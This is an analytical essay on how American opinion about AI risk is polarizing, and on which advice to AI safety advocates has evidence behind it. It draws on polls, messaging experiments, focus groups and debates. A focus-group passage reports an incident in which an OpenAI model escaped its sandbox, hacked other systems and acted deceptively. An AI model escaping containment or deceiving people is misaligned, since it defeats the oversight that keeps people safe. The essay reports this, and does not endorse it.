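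Opinion has polarized faster over AI than over climate, but more slowly than over COVID-19. The parties' positions on Pew's question shifted by 20 points relative to each other in the three years to 2026, and liberals and conservatives shifted by the same amount on YouGov's question about human extinction. Shifts of about 30 points took eleven years on climate and eighteen months on COVID-19. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests there may be less than a decade to prevent a split over AI.

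### Which route AI is taking

AI's route to polarization looks much more like that of climate change, where politicians took sides and voters learned from them, than that of evolution. The best evidence is that the party gap reversed in three years, which views based on deep religious commitment don't usually do but views that depend on who is in power can. The changes in trust in government and companies came as Trump returned to the White House and technology leaders moved closer to him.

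The timing only partly fits the idea that politicians drove these changes. Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president, and Republican concern rose by about 13. The public as a whole seems to have been reacting to ChatGPT, with little influence from politicians. Republican concern later fell by ten points, nine of them by June 2025, more than a year before Trump plainly dismissed the danger. His general enthusiasm for AI could have influenced Republicans earlier, but so could their own use of it. The protests against data centers also started with local complaints about electricity and water, and national politicians mostly followed.

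Republican voters had not obviously adopted Trump's view of the danger by the end of September 2026. Two weeks after he called the warnings exaggerated, 54% of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October in which most voters thought both his administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly. Two weeks is a short time for a cue to spread. On Tesler's account, the Republicans who follow politics most closely should become less worried first, and the rest should change later or not at all. If those close followers stay as worried as everyone else through 2027, the comparison with climate change will look much weaker.

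## What people who speak about AI risk are advised to do, and the evidence

Most of the advice on keeping AI risk out of party politics comes from people who already worry about it, and much of it draws on the history of climate change. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote about that history for AI Impacts, compares the AI safety movement (people and groups trying to prevent an AI catastrophe) to environmentalism in the 1960s or climate activism in the 1980s, when most people hadn't made up their minds. Hardly anyone has tested the advice directly, but there are now some experiments on AI messages, and the earlier disputes provide evidence on much of the rest.

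### Allies in both parties

Heninger's most important recommendation is to build alliances in both parties by getting to know their congressional staff and analysts at conservative and liberal think tanks. He also advises against giving up on one party once a gap opens between the two. Environmentalists, for instance, could still have approached most conservative think tanks after Republicans won the House. Heninger admits that this advice relies heavily on a single case.

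Experiments on climate and vaccines support the first recommendation, since Republicans usually responded better to Republican speakers than to Democratic ones. However, it isn't clear from the trial of Trump's vaccine advertisement whether the ad increased vaccinations. A few prominent allies also aren't enough to stop polarization, since the gap between the parties on climate kept growing while John McCain and Arnold Schwarzenegger supported climate policy.

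The closest thing to a test on AI comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. They asked each person whether they would be more or less likely to vote for their district's Democratic or Republican candidate if that candidate supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation, or speeding up permits for data centers' power supply. They chose the party and the policy at random.

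Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates from their own party who would make AI companies liable. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions. But the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in heavily Republican states would oppose Republican candidates who tried to speed up AI.

This suggests that a Republican can be tough on AI companies without angering Republican voters, whereas Bob Inglis angered them by supporting a carbon tax. But people are poor at predicting their own votes, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge. The experiment also didn't test whether a Republican who warns that AI might escape human control would persuade other Republicans, and nobody seems to have published one that does. A registered trial called *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which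 ran from August to November 2026, asked people to reflect on one of their identities before they divided $100 among four organizations. It varied what participants thought about themselves, not who was speaking to them, and its results aren't out yet.

The timing of changes in opinion gives some support to Heninger's advice not to give up on a party. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the White House and Congress. The project's author suggests that people may like powerful new technology more when their own party is in charge. If so, Republicans could become more wary under a Democratic president, and advocates who had given up on them would have to start again.

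Waiting also has a drawback. AI policy now has settled coalitions and established party cues, and Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early agreement among state legislators to how new the issue was, when it had neither.

### Unrelated causes and neutral language

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 forum essay, compares AI safety advocates who post about housing or the Middle East to a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She warns Congress about it, but between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform, and people would start to wonder whether she really believed in the asteroid.

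The author accepts that the movement has to engage in politics, because licensing AI and signing treaties are political acts, but wants it to avoid "hobby politics," meaning all other politics. The author advises organizations to take no position on other issues, people with public roles to keep their other causes to themselves, and the movement to look for champions on both the left and the right. Heninger similarly argues that environmental groups took on their Democratic allies' other causes, which made it harder for anyone else to join them.

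The vaccine disputes offer some support for this advice. By Kahan's account, Merck's choice of lobbying partner put off religious conservatives, and in an experiment, a message that grouped vaccines with evolution and climate change began to divide people. But neither case tested the effect of a speaker's unrelated opinions. A reader of the essay offered the programmer Richard Stallman as a counterexample. Stallman posts about climate almost daily and about many other subjects, and the reader never doubted that he took climate seriously. The essayist replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own causes by communicating poorly.

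Other advocates recommend describing AI risk in universal terms, such as concern for future generations, or as a technical problem. They often cite the ozone layer, where scientists could measure the damage and industry helped design the solution. They also want AI companies to report dangerous incidents to a confidential database, as aviation does, so that politicians in both parties start from the same facts.

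Language meant to appeal to everyone did not keep climate change from becoming polarized, as the essay points out. Campaigners talked about polar bears and our children's future, but some industries stood to lose money, and the proposed remedies were ones the left already liked. AI risk has both problems. Technical language has a better record, as with Idaho's law on courtroom software and flood planning in Southeast Florida. But both efforts succeeded by setting aside the disputed claim (bias in Idaho, the cause of warming in Florida), and an advocate who sets aside the claim that AI might escape control is no longer talking about AI risk.

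### The case for taking sides

Some people in the movement think it should join the political left. One commenter on the essay argued that the left already wants to restrict AI, while the right talks about beating China mainly to justify going faster. The commenter said that safety-minded researchers who disliked the left went to work for AI companies instead, and those companies ended up racing one another. Others add that the industry has already sided with the Republicans, so opposition to AI will gather on the left however carefully anyone speaks.

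Job losses could strengthen this argument, because workers displaced by AI may turn to unions, which are far larger than any group protesting against superintelligence. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Leicht sees this as a dilemma for safety advocates, but also as a threat to the alliance between technology investors and the right.

The essay's author answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it might take over. Bernie Sanders is an exception. The author also pointed out that Republicans held power. That second point has been weaker since the midterms, but Democrats still can't enact laws alone, so an alliance with only the left can't produce a federal law before 2029.

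Critics of the comparison also argue that polarization did less damage to climate policy than people assume. Climate action has support across parties in many countries, and these critics say practical problems held it back more. The Senate's unanimous vote before Kyoto partly supports this view, because the two parties agreed not to act. But it's hard to blame anything except polarization for the later reversals in federal climate policy.

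A divided legislature could also do more harm on AI than on climate change. Some people in the movement argue that climate change proved easier to deal with than many had feared, so progress was possible without much help from governments. If making AI safe stays expensive, companies may do it only when a government requires it.

A movement may also need conflict to get attention. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad coalition that turns people's anxiety and anger into political action. ("Normies" are ordinary people outside the movement.) Cautious demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can attract only a limited number of protesters. The article discusses a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and safety groups condemned, and suggests that raising the alarm without giving people a political outlet may foreseeably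 lead to such violence. A reader commented on Transformer's site that these tactics could polarize the issue, and that both mass unemployment and extinction would horrify the populist right if advocates described them in its terms.

Conflict attracts attention, but attention to climate change came with division, as in the debate over the Kyoto Protocol. Opponents of data centers have won nearly all their local ballot measures, but those campaigns weren't mainly about AI risk.

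*The Current AI Strategic Landscape*, a forum post, describes a left-right split as almost inevitable and very harmful. Its author still has "zero interest in pretending to be conservative", doesn't want conservatives to pretend either, and thinks people on each side should work separately for what they honestly believe. This seems the most realistic version of bipartisanship, because conservatives would probably notice if a progressive activist pretended to be one of them.

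### Present harms first, or catastrophe

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises speakers to begin with harms people can easily imagine happening to them. It argues that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, so they easily dismiss warnings about extinction. It notes that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of public warnings and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

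An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Mental health and inequality ranked lower, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was among the bottom two themes for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

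A forced choice like this can only rank messages against one another. A warning about extinction could come last and still make people more worried than they would have been without it, but the study had no control group to test this. Each theme also had only three messages, and one odd message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the score for mental health. The researchers, who are advocates, did not measure whether anyone acted afterward. Their focus groups suggest a problem even for the winning theme, since people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

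Job loss from AI, the most popular theme, may also be one of the more partisan, since Democrats worry about it more than Republicans do. Harm to children looks like a less partisan subject. Toscano and Stone found that about 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harming children, with strong support in both parties. But a law about children's chatbots wouldn't keep a much more powerful system under control, and parents who came to hear about chatbots might feel tricked if the speaker moved on to extinction.

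The research firm Engagious tried to make that transition work. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July 2026, the script moved from present problems to catastrophic ones by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

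In August, the researchers replaced the three executives with a real event, the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. They stopped treating catastrophe as far-fetched.

These results are promising, but the design was weak. Engagious reports no sample size and had no control group. The script also changed in other ways, including a statement in the August version admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement.

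Advocates may not need to convince everyone that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the July groups, people supported all six proposed policies, such as a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred specific rules like these to "more regulation" in general. Toscano and Stone also found that 69% of voters would hold a company liable if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% would if it convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. People seem as bothered by a loss of control as by a present harm when the example is concrete.

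Some conservative men in the focus groups objected that nothing would make China follow the same rules, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if the United States lost its lead as a result. More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. These results are better for advocates than those of Politico's poll, in which the public was divided. The difference may be because "stricter rules" sounds milder than slowing down.

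*AI scares and changing public beliefs* (2023) advises the movement to prepare for frightening incidents and to respond to them without exaggerating. A speaker who says that doom is 99% certain, given a list of assumptions, will sound arrogant to people who never hear the list. The paper also recommends showing respect and giving listeners time to think. This has a little support from the college biology study, in which leaving the decision to students was associated with slightly more acceptance of evolution.

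### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint, made by people focused on AI's present harms, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from those harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

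The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected views of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.

| Experiment | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Change from control group | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Can AI cause them? | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
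| May 2024 | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| May 2024 | How serious would they be? | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| June 2024 | Can AI cause them? | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| June 2024 | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| June 2024 | How serious would they be? | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the borderline result in May fits the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, and it did not recur a month later in a larger sample. Participants also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that people can worry about both, but participants answered just after seeing one set of headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

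The experiments can't show what happens to budgets and laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that they are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift. One version of that worry is that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and leaves present harms neglected. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid progress then made people worry about extinction. That seems right about the investment. But legislators have limited time, and nobody has shown with data whether a hearing on superintelligence replaces one on biased algorithms.

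### Debates and lectures

Eugenie Scott warned that debating creationists would make scientists look divided. Experts on AI risk are divided, so a public debate would not mislead people about that. It is less clear that debates change anyone's mind.

In June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing against it, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners.

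That result means very little. A comment on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* notes that the voting system failed at the end and the audience had to vote by email, so the two votes may have come from different people. Munk Debates also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3 points was the net change, and more people could have switched in both directions. Because more people started at yes, if 9% of each side had switched, about 6 points would have moved from yes to no and 3 from no to yes, for the same net change.

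A lecture at Harvard in March 2026 had a more encouraging result for people worried about AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction, then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that respondents' median estimate of the risk if nobody restrains AI companies rose from 50% to 70%. The increase looks large because respondents chose from broad ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by only 6 points, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times.

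| How much people had heard about AI risk | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

It makes sense that newcomers moved the most, since the others had probably heard the arguments before, but there were only 15 newcomers. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. There was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The survey had no question about party, so it can't show whether a lecture like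 this would bring Democrats and Republicans closer together or push them apart.

### How the advice ranks

The table ranks the advice by the strength of its evidence. The advice to use speakers from both parties ranks second because the supporting experiments cover two other issues and some took place outside the laboratory, though none tested it directly on AI risk.

| Rank | Advice | Evidence | A better test |
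|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't avoid talk of catastrophe for fear of distracting people from present harms | Strong for individual opinion, none for budgets and laws | Track what legislators and funders work on |
| 2 | Find speakers from both parties | Fairly strong on climate and vaccines | Give the same AI warning from a Republican, a Democrat and an unnamed speaker |
| 3 | Begin with concrete harms or a real incident | Moderate for getting attention, weak for raising concern about AI risk | Add a control group and a follow-up weeks later |
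| 4 | Keep unrelated causes out | Weak | Show the same speaker with and without other political posts |
| 5 | Use universal or technical language | Weak, and mostly from individual cases | Describe one bill in several ways to voters of both parties |
| 6 | Hold public debates and lectures | Very weak | Invite people at random and record their party |
| 7 | Join the left, or seek conflict | Almost none on persuasion | Compare similar local campaigns that chose different allies |

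Advice needs stronger evidence when following it would do more harm if it were wrong. An organization loses almost nothing by staying quiet about zoning, so weak evidence is enough to recommend that. Joining one party's coalition is much harder to undo, so recommending it should require better evidence than anyone has produced so far.
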